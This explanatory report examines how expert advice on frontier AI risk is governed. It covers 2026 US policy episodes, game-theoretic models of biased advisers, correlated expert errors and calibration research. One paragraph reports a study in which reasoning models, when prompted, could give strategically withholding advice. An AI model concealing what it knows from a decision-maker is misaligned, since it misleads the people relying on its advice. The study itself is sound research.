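# How Expert Advice on Frontier AI Risk Is Governed: Influence, Overconfidence and Institutional Checks

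## Who advises on AI risk, and where advice can go wrong

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. Few decision-makers, whether ministers, officials, company boards or executives, can judge for themselves whether such a model is safe to release. They rely on technical advisers, who provide specialist knowledge but have no formal power to decide. The decision-makers hold that power and answer for the result. Rules and habits determine who gets to advise, what advisers must disclose, who checks their work, and whether anyone has to listen. Drug regulators and defence ministries have dealt with the problem of governing expert advice for decades. The problem is newer in AI, and it became pressing in 2026, when the US government began to intervene in the release of particular models.

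### The decisions and who makes them

In the United States, the company formally decides whether to release a model. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, expressly creates no mandatory licence. Under the order, a developer may volunteer to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of cyber capability and after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and defence officials.

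In practice, the administration may have gone beyond the text. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun choosing which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. Conner nonetheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

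Inside a company, executives usually decide, though sometimes the board does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for such choices. If the company's case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, it needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, according to the research group GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The marginal risk argument is roughly that a model adds little to the danger already present from other companies' models. In September, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord on internal and external reviews, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

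Governments can also act against a model that people are already using. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites the administration's June order that Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

For now, the companies decide whether to pause development. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and has suggested letting the government block training or releases. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the firms they bind. Both positions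 appear in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

Responsibility for responding to an incident is divided between companies and government. Company engineers can switch off their own system. Executive Order 14409 put the Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director to find software flaws and coordinate patches. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) saw no clear reason for choosing the Treasury and guessed that the choice reflected Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's large role in AI policy.

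All of these decision-makers draw on a small pool of specialists. Much of the evidence about an unreleased model sits inside the company that built it, and few people in government can produce their own evidence. The Commerce Department's testing centre, called CAISI from June 2025 and CAISSI by November 2026, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that a director was hired and fired within days in April, that a successor resigned after a few months, and that the centre has since had only an acting head, who also runs its parent institute. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that the centre could keep up with the work, and cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson's observation that six models had recently come out in three months.

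### From evidence to decision

Advice starts with evidence, such as test results or incident reports. Experts judge what the evidence implies, ideally giving a probability. They turn that judgement into advice, which may be blunter or more cautious than what they privately believe. The decision-maker then weighs the advice against matters the experts may never have been asked about, such as cost, law or competition with China. Any of these steps can fail even when the others work, and the fix depends on which one failed. For example, more testing will not help if the results never reach the minister.

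Missing evidence undermined part of a plan for a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data for researchers. Congress commissioned a task force in 2020 to study the idea and required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. The task force's 104-page final report spent two paragraphs on whether the cost of computing keeps people outside the big companies from doing AI work. *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (Mittelsteadt, 2023) argues that market research would have shown this barrier to be small in most cases. That is debatable, at least for frontier models, which cost a great deal to train, but Mittelsteadt's criticism that the task force barely examined the question holds either way. Executive Order 14409 could also leave a gap, since the Congressional Research Service points out that coverage suffers if major developers decline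 to take part.

A well-known example of overconfident judgement comes from AI itself. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. Five years later, hospitals still employed radiologists and trained new ones. Hinton knew the technology as well as anyone, but he got the pace wrong, and a radiologist's job includes a good deal besides reading scans.

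Advice can also fail to reach people who could use or check it. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Officials may well have kept reading the findings in private, but everyone else lost access, including members of Congress, who began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and outside researchers, who might have caught mistakes in them.

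Sometimes governments don't ask the relevant experts for advice. In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, civil society groups and operators of critical infrastructure. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, the agency that helps those operators defend themselves, had no visible role in the project.

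### Calibration, overconfidence and conflicts of interest

One wrong forecast, even a famous one, proves little about the forecaster, because anyone who is 90% sure should be wrong one time in ten. Forecasters have to be judged on a record of many forecasts. An adviser is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match outcomes, so that about 80% of the things they call 80% likely happen.

Suppose an adviser makes ten forecasts, each at 90% confidence, and six come true. A well-calibrated adviser would get about nine right on average. If the forecasts are independent, a well-calibrated adviser has about a 1.3% chance of getting six or fewer right, so the result is probably not bad luck. But if all ten depend on a single assumption, such as that one training method will keep working, they are closer to one forecast than to ten, and the four misses are much weaker evidence of poor calibration.

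Unless the misses were bad luck, this adviser is overconfident. Overconfidence means stating probabilities that are too extreme, or ranges that are too narrow, for what one knows. An adviser who gives 90% ranges for the dates of future AI capabilities, and sees half the dates fall outside them, is also overconfident. Well-calibrated advice can still be unhelpful. If the adviser had said 60% for each of the ten forecasts, the calibration would have been perfect, but nobody could have used the forecasts to tell which six would come true. For the gravest AI risks, there is no set of past catastrophes to check forecasts against, so any estimate of how well calibrated experts are about them has to rely on their record with nearer and smaller questions.

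An honest adviser can still be overconfident or have a conflict of interest, which is a financial, career or personal stake that could bias their judgement. An engineer whose shares rise when a model ships has a conflict even if her safety assessment is impeccable. Advisory bodies usually ask for a declaration of interests, a written statement of such stakes made to the body or to the public. If a stake bears on a particular question, they may also require recusal, which means that the adviser stands aside from that question. A professor who consults for OpenAI might declare the contract and leave the room when the committee discusses an OpenAI model, but stay for everything else.

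Recusal is difficult when there are few experts, because a committee that excludes everyone with ties to a frontier company may have few people left who have worked on a frontier model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for funding. Involving them would add a step that takes time and staff. The paper also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. This leaves no qualified outsider in a position to catch an error, though it is not a conflict of interest in the usual sense, since the director gains nothing from either answer.

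### Four positions an adviser can hold

A leader's personal adviser has access and few constraints. Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of Executive Order 14409 on 21 May 2026, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already in the air. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Sacks, who had by then left his post as the White House's AI and crypto czar, had phoned the president that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", as one official put it. He reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into licensing. Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also helped persuade the White House, and that OpenAI had supported the order. According to PYMNTS, Musk publicly disputed having pressed for the delay. Trump signed a version twelve days later. Frazier and Rozenshtein had discussed a 90-day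 window for early access, while the signed order allows up to 30 days. The calls may or may not explain the difference, and outsiders have little way to find out, because a private phone call normally leaves no minutes and requires no declaration of interests.

Committee members work under a remit and usually under rules of procedure, so outsiders can at least learn who they are. Members do not control whether anyone acts on their advice, or even whether they meet. In November 2026, shortly after the Democrats' midterm victories, the White House cancelled, or at least delayed, a technology panel that included Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang (Rowe, 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*).

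Employees of a testing agency can examine models directly and have no product to sell, but they answer to superiors. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money, which could happen even if the critics are right.

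Advisers employed by the company under review see the most, including the training process, the safeguards that failed, and the model before outsiders have access to it. The company also pays their salaries and stands to gain from the release. Anthropic's policy provides for external reviewers and for risk reports that, according to GovAI, set out the company's reasons for going ahead. Advisers can also hold more than one position at once, as when chief executives who make decisions about their own companies' models advise governments on all companies' models.

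### Too much influence, or too little

Some critics worry that experts gain power without having to answer for it. Mittelsteadt gives examples from 2023. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed licences for powerful models at a US Senate hearing, and by the end of the month Pennsylvania legislators had introduced a bill to study the idea. In Britain, Rishi Sunak's government changed its tone on AI risk after he met the heads of AI companies, and within days adopted a policy that witnesses had urged at the Senate hearing. Mittelsteadt concedes that nobody can measure this influence, and the officials may already have been moving in that direction.

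A stronger reason for the worry is that the White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large companies have read the framework, but open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. People who cannot read the framework cannot contest the expert judgement behind it. Defenders of delegation reply that somebody competent has to write the rules. Representative Ted Lieu, who drafted his own bill, argued that legislators "lack the necessary knowledge to set laws and guidelines".

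The opposite worry is that officials override the experts or shut them out. Examples include the halted reports, the missing cybersecurity agency and the president's response to warnings about superintelligence. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026) reports that he called the fear that it could threaten human existence a hoax and said he would not allow a slowdown. An elected leader is entitled to reject advice, since otherwise the advisers would be making the decisions. It is more of a problem when a leader rejects advice without hearing it or keeps it from others who need it. Sacks's phone call is an example of both worries, because he had already left the job of AI czar when he apparently stopped a national policy, and officials working on that policy did not know he was calling. Frazier and Rozenshtein blame the lack of any reliable process for settling disagreements about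 frontier AI, an explanation that people on either side could accept.

Mittelsteadt, himself a computer scientist, argues that AI policy defers too much to technologists. On the National AI Advisory Committee, he counted 22 technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives and four members with other backgrounds. He says such people can speak about how models work, but not with authority about labour markets, copyright or schools. He objects to hearing only from technologists and to laws that reserve the leading seats for them, but he does not want government to have less technical skill. He cites a survey in which 87% of government leaders saw significant gaps in their agencies' AI resources, as well as the disastrous launch of Healthcare.gov in 2013.

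His count is from 2023 and groups company executives with university scientists, whose interests can be quite different. Still, the officials the NSA director consults about covered models all come from security or technology posts. They are probably the right group for measuring whether a model can break into computers. But whether a rural hospital or a community bank could withstand the attacks depends partly on staffing, budgets and old equipment, and the people who know about those are not guaranteed a place in the consultation.

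## Theories of when expert advice can be trusted

Economists who study advice usually assume that the adviser knows the answer, and ask how much of it she will share with someone whose aims differ from hers. Philosophers have worried more about how an outsider can tell who knows the answer, and whether advisers can keep their own values out of their advice. Statistical work on groups shows that a large panel may provide little more information than one or two people would.

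### What a biased adviser will reveal

Suppose a minister has to decide how tightly to restrict a new AI model, on a scale from 0 (no restrictions) to 1 (a ban). The right setting equals the model's true risk, measured on the same scale. The minister thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. His adviser knows the risk exactly but, whatever it is, she wants restrictions somewhat tighter than he would if he knew it too. The Crawford–Sobel model, introduced in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), shows how much such an adviser can credibly say.

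The true risk is θ, the minister's choice is a, and the adviser's bias is b. The minister loses (a − θ)² and the adviser loses (a − θ − b)², so large misses hurt both much more than small ones. If the risk is 0.5 and b is 0.1, the minister wants to choose 0.5 and the adviser wants him to choose 0.6. Both know b. The adviser faces no direct penalty for anything she says, and the minister cannot check her advice or commit in advance to how he will respond.

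Exact reports can't stay credible under these conditions. If the minister believed the adviser's numbers, she would say 0.6 when the risk was 0.5. He would learn to subtract 0.1, she would then add 0.2, and so on. Vague reports can stay credible, because the adviser can exaggerate them only by a large amount. Suppose she reports only which interval the risk lies in, and the minister picks the midpoint of that interval. She will report honestly as long as she likes the midpoints of two neighboring intervals equally well whenever the risk is on the boundary between them.

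That condition determines the lengths of the intervals. At a boundary t, with an interval of length ℓ below it and one of length m above it, the midpoints are t − ℓ/2 and t + m/2. Her favourite choice, t + b, must lie halfway between them, so m = ℓ + 4b. Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it, as Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. If N intervals add up to 1, the shortest has length (1 − 2N(N−1)b)/N. This length must be positive, so the number of distinguishable messages is at most the largest N for which 2N(N−1)b is less than 1.

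With b = 0.1, two messages give 0.4, which is allowed, and three give 1.2, which is not. The lower interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3, so the adviser says "low" when the risk is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The minister responds with 0.15 or 0.65. At a risk of 0.3, the adviser would like a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. The minister's expected loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 without advice. The adviser's expected loss is about 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if the minister always knew the truth. The adviser would therefore be better off if she could commit to being honest, but she cannot do so in this model.

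Once b reaches 1/4, the minister can learn nothing from the adviser's message. With two messages, "low" and "high", the cutoff between them is 1/2 − 2b, which is zero when b is 1/4. Suppose an adviser with a bias of 0.3 knows that the risk is zero, so she wants the minister to choose 0.3. Saying "low" would lead to a choice near 0, while saying "high" would lead to about 0.5, which is closer to 0.3. She therefore says "high" even when the risk is zero, and the minister learns nothing from hearing it. The same reasoning applies in reverse to an adviser who wants looser restrictions, such as an engineer whose shares rise when the model is released.

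Smaller biases allow finer advice. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, find that three messages are possible if b is below 1/12, and four if it is below 1/24. At any level of bias, there is also an outcome in which the minister ignores the adviser and she, knowing this, says nothing useful. Theorists usually set it aside because both sides do better when communication is as fine as the incentives allow. But a minister and an adviser who have fallen out could easily get stuck in this outcome.

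The theory probably understates how honest people are. In laboratory versions of the game, human advisers often reveal more than it predicts. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight language models in the adviser's role and found that they revealed even more. The models usually stated the true value plus their bias, so anyone who knew the bias could subtract it to recover the true value. On a scale where 1 means full disclosure, they scored about 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, where the theory predicts 0.18. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. Reasoning models could produce the strategic answer, sometimes nearly every time, when a prompt told them how many intervals to use. So the theory explains what an adviser has an incentive to hide better than it predicts what she will hide.

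A minister can sometimes learn more from a biased adviser by asking which of two options is better than by asking whether either is good. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller wants to sell one of two goods and doesn't care which. If she praises both, the buyer has no reason to listen, but she can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an engineer who needs a model to ship may give poor advice on whether it is safe but decent advice on which of two safeguards works better, provided both would delay the release equally.

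The minister could also let the adviser with a bias of 0.1 set the restrictions herself, up to a ceiling of 0.9. She would usually overshoot by 0.1, but she would use everything she knows, and in the model his expected loss would fall from 0.031 to under 0.009. A minister might still reasonably keep the final decision, since the model does not include any benefit from having a decision-maker whom voters or shareholders can hold responsible.

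Two extensions are especially relevant to AI companies. In Jain and Roy's paper, a regional manager wants more capacity than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. If headquarters published everything it learned about demand, she could credibly make five distinctions about local conditions after weak news and none after strong news. If the pay of a company's safety staff depends on sales, their advice could likewise become less informative as a release becomes more valuable. In Pei (2015), an adviser who has to pay for her own information passes on all of it, because she has no reason to buy details that she would later withhold. However, a company that shares every test result may have chosen not to run some of the tests.

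### A second adviser

Whether a second adviser helps depends mostly on which way that adviser is biased. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) model two advisers who both know the truth and speak in turn, with the second hearing the first.

Suppose two advisers want tighter restrictions than the minister does, one by 1/40 and the other by 1/9. If the minister consults only the less biased adviser, his expected loss is 0.0083. If he could consult both without either knowing about the other, the loss would fall slightly, to 0.0081. But when each knows that the other is speaking, each adjusts her report to allow for the other's. The best outcome in which both reports affect his decision then has a loss of 0.0247, about three times the loss from hearing the first adviser alone. Krishna and Morgan conclude that a minister gains nothing by adding a more biased adviser who leans the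 same way. Hearing from a company's chief scientist and then its chief executive may therefore be no better than hearing from the scientist alone.

Advisers who lean in opposite directions can discourage each other from misreporting the risk. Suppose the first adviser wants looser restrictions than the minister, and the second is the earlier adviser with a bias of +0.1. The minister follows the first adviser's number unless the second asks for at least 0.2 more, in which case he follows hers. If the true risk is 0.5 and the first adviser says 0.5, the second would like 0.6 but can get only 0.5, or 0.7 and above. She gains nothing by objecting, so she agrees. If the first adviser instead says 0.45, the second can object and get 0.65, which she prefers to 0.45. The first adviser would then face tighter restrictions than if he had been honest, so he tells the truth.

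This works whenever the true risk is below 0.8. Above that, the second adviser cannot ask for 0.2 more because the scale ends at 1, and the minister chooses 0.9. His expected loss is less than 0.001, compared with 0.031 when he hears only the second adviser. The method fails if both advisers are extremists, meaning that each is biased by 1/2 or more. *A model of expertise* (2001), the published version, adds that a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can reveal the whole truth.

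These large gains depend on both advisers knowing the risk exactly, which no one does for a frontier model. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, requires the result to hold when advisers observe the truth with some noise. Advisers then no longer reveal everything they know, but the decision-maker still does best to consult those with small and opposite biases. The preference for opposite biases also depends on the set-up. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, the decision-maker delegates part of the choice and does better with two experts who have equal biases.

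The second adviser hears the first and can answer, and this part of the theory seems the most likely to carry over to real governments. David Sacks and Dario Amodei lean in opposite directions on AI regulation, so in principle they are a useful pair. But the officials working on the draft executive order did not know about Sacks's phone call to the president, so none of them could answer him.

### Why nine experts can be worth fewer than two

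A common reason for consulting several experts is that their mistakes cancel out. How much they cancel depends on whether the mistakes are independent. Suppose each of n experts gives an estimate whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n², which simplifies to σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

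Adding experts shrinks the second term and leaves the first unchanged. With nine experts and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is σ²(0.5 + 0.5/9), or about 0.556σ². About 1.8 independent experts (1/0.556) would give the same variance. Even an unlimited number of such correlated experts would be worth only two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed the general case, in which some experts may be more accurate or more closely correlated than others, and found that this limit is often surprisingly low.

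| Correlation of errors | Nine experts are worth | A hundred experts are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The formula can also guide the choice of a tenth panel member. With a correlation of 0.5, adding another expert of the same kind raises the panel's worth from 1.8 to 1.82. Adding an equally accurate expert whose errors are independent of the others' raises it to 2.8, but only if the minister gives that person about a third of the weight. In a simple average, the outsider gets a tenth of the weight and the panel is worth about 2.2. Methods that weight experts by their past performance are meant to recover some of that difference. In practice outsiders may know less, which reduces the gain, but an outsider has to be considerably less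 accurate before a tenth insider becomes the better choice.

Agreement among experts can mislead when their errors are correlated, and there are several reasons to expect this among AI experts. Many specialists trained in the same few university groups and laboratories, and may have picked up the same intuitions about how fast models improve. Colleagues at one company see the same internal results and often own shares in it. Nearly every outside assessment of an unreleased model may rely on one set of tests that the developer supplied. If those tests missed a dangerous ability, even careful reviewers will probably all miss it too.

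Experts may also copy each other on purpose. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers who care about their reputations. Able managers receive useful information and the rest receive noise, but nobody, including the managers, knows who is able. Able managers tend to receive similar information because it reflects the same reality, so observers treat agreement as a sign of ability. A manager who goes second can therefore protect her reputation by copying the first, even when her own information points the other way. If both are wrong, observers may decide that two able managers were unlucky, whereas she would look incompetent if she were wrong alone.

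Krishna and Morgan cite a related result by Ottaviani and Sørensen, in which experts who are consulted one after another and want later events to prove them right may, too, ignore what they know and follow the earlier speakers. This complicates the case for letting the second adviser hear the first. A second adviser who cares about the policy will use what she has heard to contradict the first, but one who cares about looking competent may repeat the first's advice. Since a minister can rarely tell which kind he has, it would be sensible to collect separate written estimates before holding the debate.

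### How an outsider can choose between experts

Ministers whose experts disagree usually can't tell who is right by examining the science themselves. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem and considers five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

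Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, who can't check most of the premises or judge how well they support the conclusion. But the novice can still watch the experts respond to each other. If one answers every objection and the other never manages to, Goldman thinks that is some evidence that the first knows more, though he warns that a quick and polished answer may reflect coaching. Debates about an unreleased AI model are harder to judge, because some premises are company secrets and the opposing expert may not have the information needed to challenge them.

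Counting how many experts agree has the weakness that the correlation formula describes, and Goldman describes the same weakness for yes-or-no questions. If expert X believes a claim, expert Y's agreement is extra evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false. A follower who accepts whatever a guru believes therefore adds no evidence, even if the guru is nearly always right.

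Agreement among experts is much stronger evidence when they reach their conclusions independently. Suppose each expert is right 70% of the time and the odds start even. If nine experts independently reach the same conclusion, the odds in its favour rise to about 2,000 to 1. If eight of them simply adopted the first expert's view, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as with one expert. The minister can't tell from a letter with nine signatures which of these happened. But an expert who studies the first expert's reasons, looks for overlooked flaws and finds none does give the minister new evidence.

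Goldman argues that credentials are also a form of agreement, because the people who award them certify that the candidate has mastered what they themselves believe and do. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's criticism of the mental health professions, where credentials are common but, according to Dawes, much of the expertise behind them is doubtful. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone understands how models work, but it is weaker evidence that they can predict how criminals will use them.

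An expert's interests are easier to find out about, and they do seem to matter. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies might pay mainly for studies of drugs that already look promising. If a minister knows only that one expert has a stake and another doesn't, he has a fair reason to lean towards the second. But Goldman points out that a whole field can share a bias, for instance by overstating its findings to win funding. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when every available expert may have an interest, and suspects that this is the usual situation. It is common in AI, where company staff have shares and salaries at stake, and outside critics may depend on funders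 who are worried about the technology.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. In his example, few people can work out today whether a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given date in the next century, but anyone standing there on the day can see whether the prediction was right. An expert whose predictions are repeatedly right must know something, and a novice can establish that without learning any astronomy. Experts with proven records can then vouch for other experts.

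Judging experts by their track records works badly for rare disasters. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe should shift a neutral observer's odds towards the second expert by a factor of only about 1.09. If the experts had said 10% and 1%, the factor would be about 2.6, which is still modest. In either case, a catastrophe would shift the odds about tenfold towards the first expert, but too late to be useful. A good record on nearer-term questions, such as when models will pass particular tests, may not carry over to judging catastrophes.

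*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that novices who are unsure which of several rival experts to trust should not expect to reach a justified choice reliably. That may be right for a citizen reading the news, or for Goldman's juror, who cannot look up a witness's past predictions. A government is better placed because it can ask advisers for probabilities, record them and check them years later. It can also pay for a second set of tests, so that at least some of the agreement among its experts is independent.

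### How much evidence is enough

Advisers make value judgments even when they have no stake in the outcome. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic argument for this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner argued that accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient requires much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

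For example, if releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one, a decision-maker should hold back any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Two advisers with these different thresholds could agree that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous but disagree about whether to call it safe, even if neither has misread the evidence or been paid to take a side. An honest adviser could also come to have the bias b in the Crawford–Sobel model this way, if she dreads a catastrophe more than the minister does.

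Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let the person who has to act supply the values. He added that a single finding may bear on many decisions in which mistakes would do different amounts of harm, so no one threshold for accepting it could suit them all. For example, an estimate of a model's hacking ability might matter both to a decision about releasing the model and to a hospital planning its security budget. This division of labour appeals to people who think elected officials should make the value judgements.

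Rudner had anticipated something like this. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that being 5% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. Jeffrey seems to be right on this point.

Heather Douglas made a more difficult objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that scientists have to make choices long before they reach a probability. She discussed studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, in which pathologists had to classify borderline cases on slides of rat livers. Pathologists who count doubtful slides as tumours risk a false alarm, and those who don't risk missing a real danger. Any probability calculated from the data depends on those judgements.

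AI testing has the same feature. Suppose a model completes nine of the ten steps of a simulated break-in and fails the last because of a formatting error. A tester has to decide whether to count that as a success, whether to let the model try again, and how many days to spend looking for better instructions. Reporting a separate probability for every combination of ten yes-or-no choices would produce 1,024 probabilities, too many for a minister to use, but the tester could show how the result changes with the two or three choices that matter most. Jeffrey's advice is still worth following, because a probability depends less on the adviser's values than a verdict of "safe" does, even though it still depends on them to some extent.

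In her later work, Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence an adviser demands but may not replace evidence. For example, an adviser who fears cyberattacks may ask for more testing before she calls a model safe, but she may not record a failed attack as a successful one.

### Brokers, advocates and the boundary of science

If some values always get into advice, advisers need to know how openly to act on them. Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007) describes several roles an adviser can take. An issue advocate tries to narrow the decision-maker's choices, usually to one. An honest broker lays out the options, including ones the broker dislikes, and explains what each would probably lead to. A science arbiter answers factual questions and stays out of the decision.

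Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models is advocacy in this sense. A broker would present it alongside a longer wait, a shorter wait, outside monitoring without a wait, and doing nothing. Pielke thinks democracies need open advocates, but he objects to advocates who pose as arbiters and present a policy preference as though the science required it. He thinks factual advice can settle a matter when people share a goal and uncertainty is low, as when a tornado is approaching and everyone wants to survive. When people disagree about goals, more facts won't settle the matter, and a broker is more useful. Frontier AI looks much more like the second case, since people disagree about how to weigh catastrophe against lost medical progress or falling behind China.

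Honest brokering is hard for one person, because someone has to decide which options are realistic enough to list, and that choice can sway the outcome as much as a recommendation would. Pielke thinks a committee with varied views is better suited to it. The inductive risk argument is also an objection to his arbiter role, because even a plain factual answer may depend on how the expert treated borderline cases.

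Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how science and law interact, is more doubtful that anyone can fix the boundary between science and policy in advance. *The Fifth Branch* (1990) examines scientific advisers to US regulators such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. The agencies and their advisers kept renegotiating which questions counted as science and which as policy. Calling a question scientific gives experts authority over it and protects the answer from political attack, so every side has reason to fight over the label. Jasanoff found that nobody managed to confine advisers to purely technical matters, and that advisory committees often worked better when the boundary stayed somewhat flexible.

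The "covered frontier model" in Executive Order 14409 is an example. Someone has to choose how capable a model must be to count as covered, which means weighing the burden of reviewing harmless models against the danger of missing a harmful one. The decision looks like measurement because the NSA director relies on a test. Jasanoff's work suggests that giving the choice to a different official won't make it purely technical. Pielke would at least want the people who set the threshold to say that they are making a choice and to show the alternatives.

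### The sizes of real biases and correlations

How much these problems matter depends on numbers that theory doesn't supply, such as the size of an adviser's bias. In the Crawford–Sobel model, an adviser with a bias of 0.02 leaves the minister with about 8% of the loss he would suffer without advice. With a bias of 0.2, the figure is 73%. A minister who knows that an adviser owns shares or has signed an open letter still doesn't know how biased the advice is, and the experiments on disclosure suggest that people adjust poorly for declared interests.

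Correlations between experts are easier to measure, at least in fields where the right answers eventually become known. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, used panels of experts who had answered questions whose answers researchers could check. The accuracy of one expert's best guess was modestly correlated with the accuracy of the others'. Whether their 90% ranges contained the truth was much less correlated. Agreement within a panel did not predict how well the panel performed. These results are somewhat more encouraging than a correlation of 0.5 would be, though they may not apply to AI. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports large differences between fields in how much experts agree, and INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, mentions an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. If the managers' errors were as correlated as their forecasts, even a very large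 group of managers would be no more informative than 1.7 independent ones.

Nobody can directly calculate how correlated experts' errors are on the most serious AI risks, because there are no known answers to check their judgments against. A panel of nine might provide as much information as five independent experts or fewer than two, and a minister can't tell which from the panel's unanimous report alone.

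## Experiments on confidence, group discussion and disclosure

Advisers cannot be scored on past AI catastrophes because there have been none, but psychologists can ask people to estimate quantities with known answers and count how often they are wrong. They can also give each member of a group different evidence, or pay an adviser to mislead, and observe the effects.

### Ranges that are too narrow

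In 1969 Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard Business School students who already knew the basics of decision analysis to estimate a series of uncertain quantities. For each quantity, the students gave a range that they thought had a 1% chance of being too high and a 1% chance of being too low. The truth should have fallen outside these ranges 2% of the time, but it did so 46% of the time. Another group of these students gave ranges that should have missed the truth once in 500 tries, but missed it 40% of the time.

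Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed this experiment and the many that followed it. They concluded that 20 to 50% of true values fell outside people's 98% ranges. The problem persisted even when people had good data. Brown (1973) gave 31 people historical figures for each of 14 quantities, such as eight years of the consumer price index, and their 98% ranges still missed the true value 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, using the lowest and highest past figures as the range would have produced no misses.

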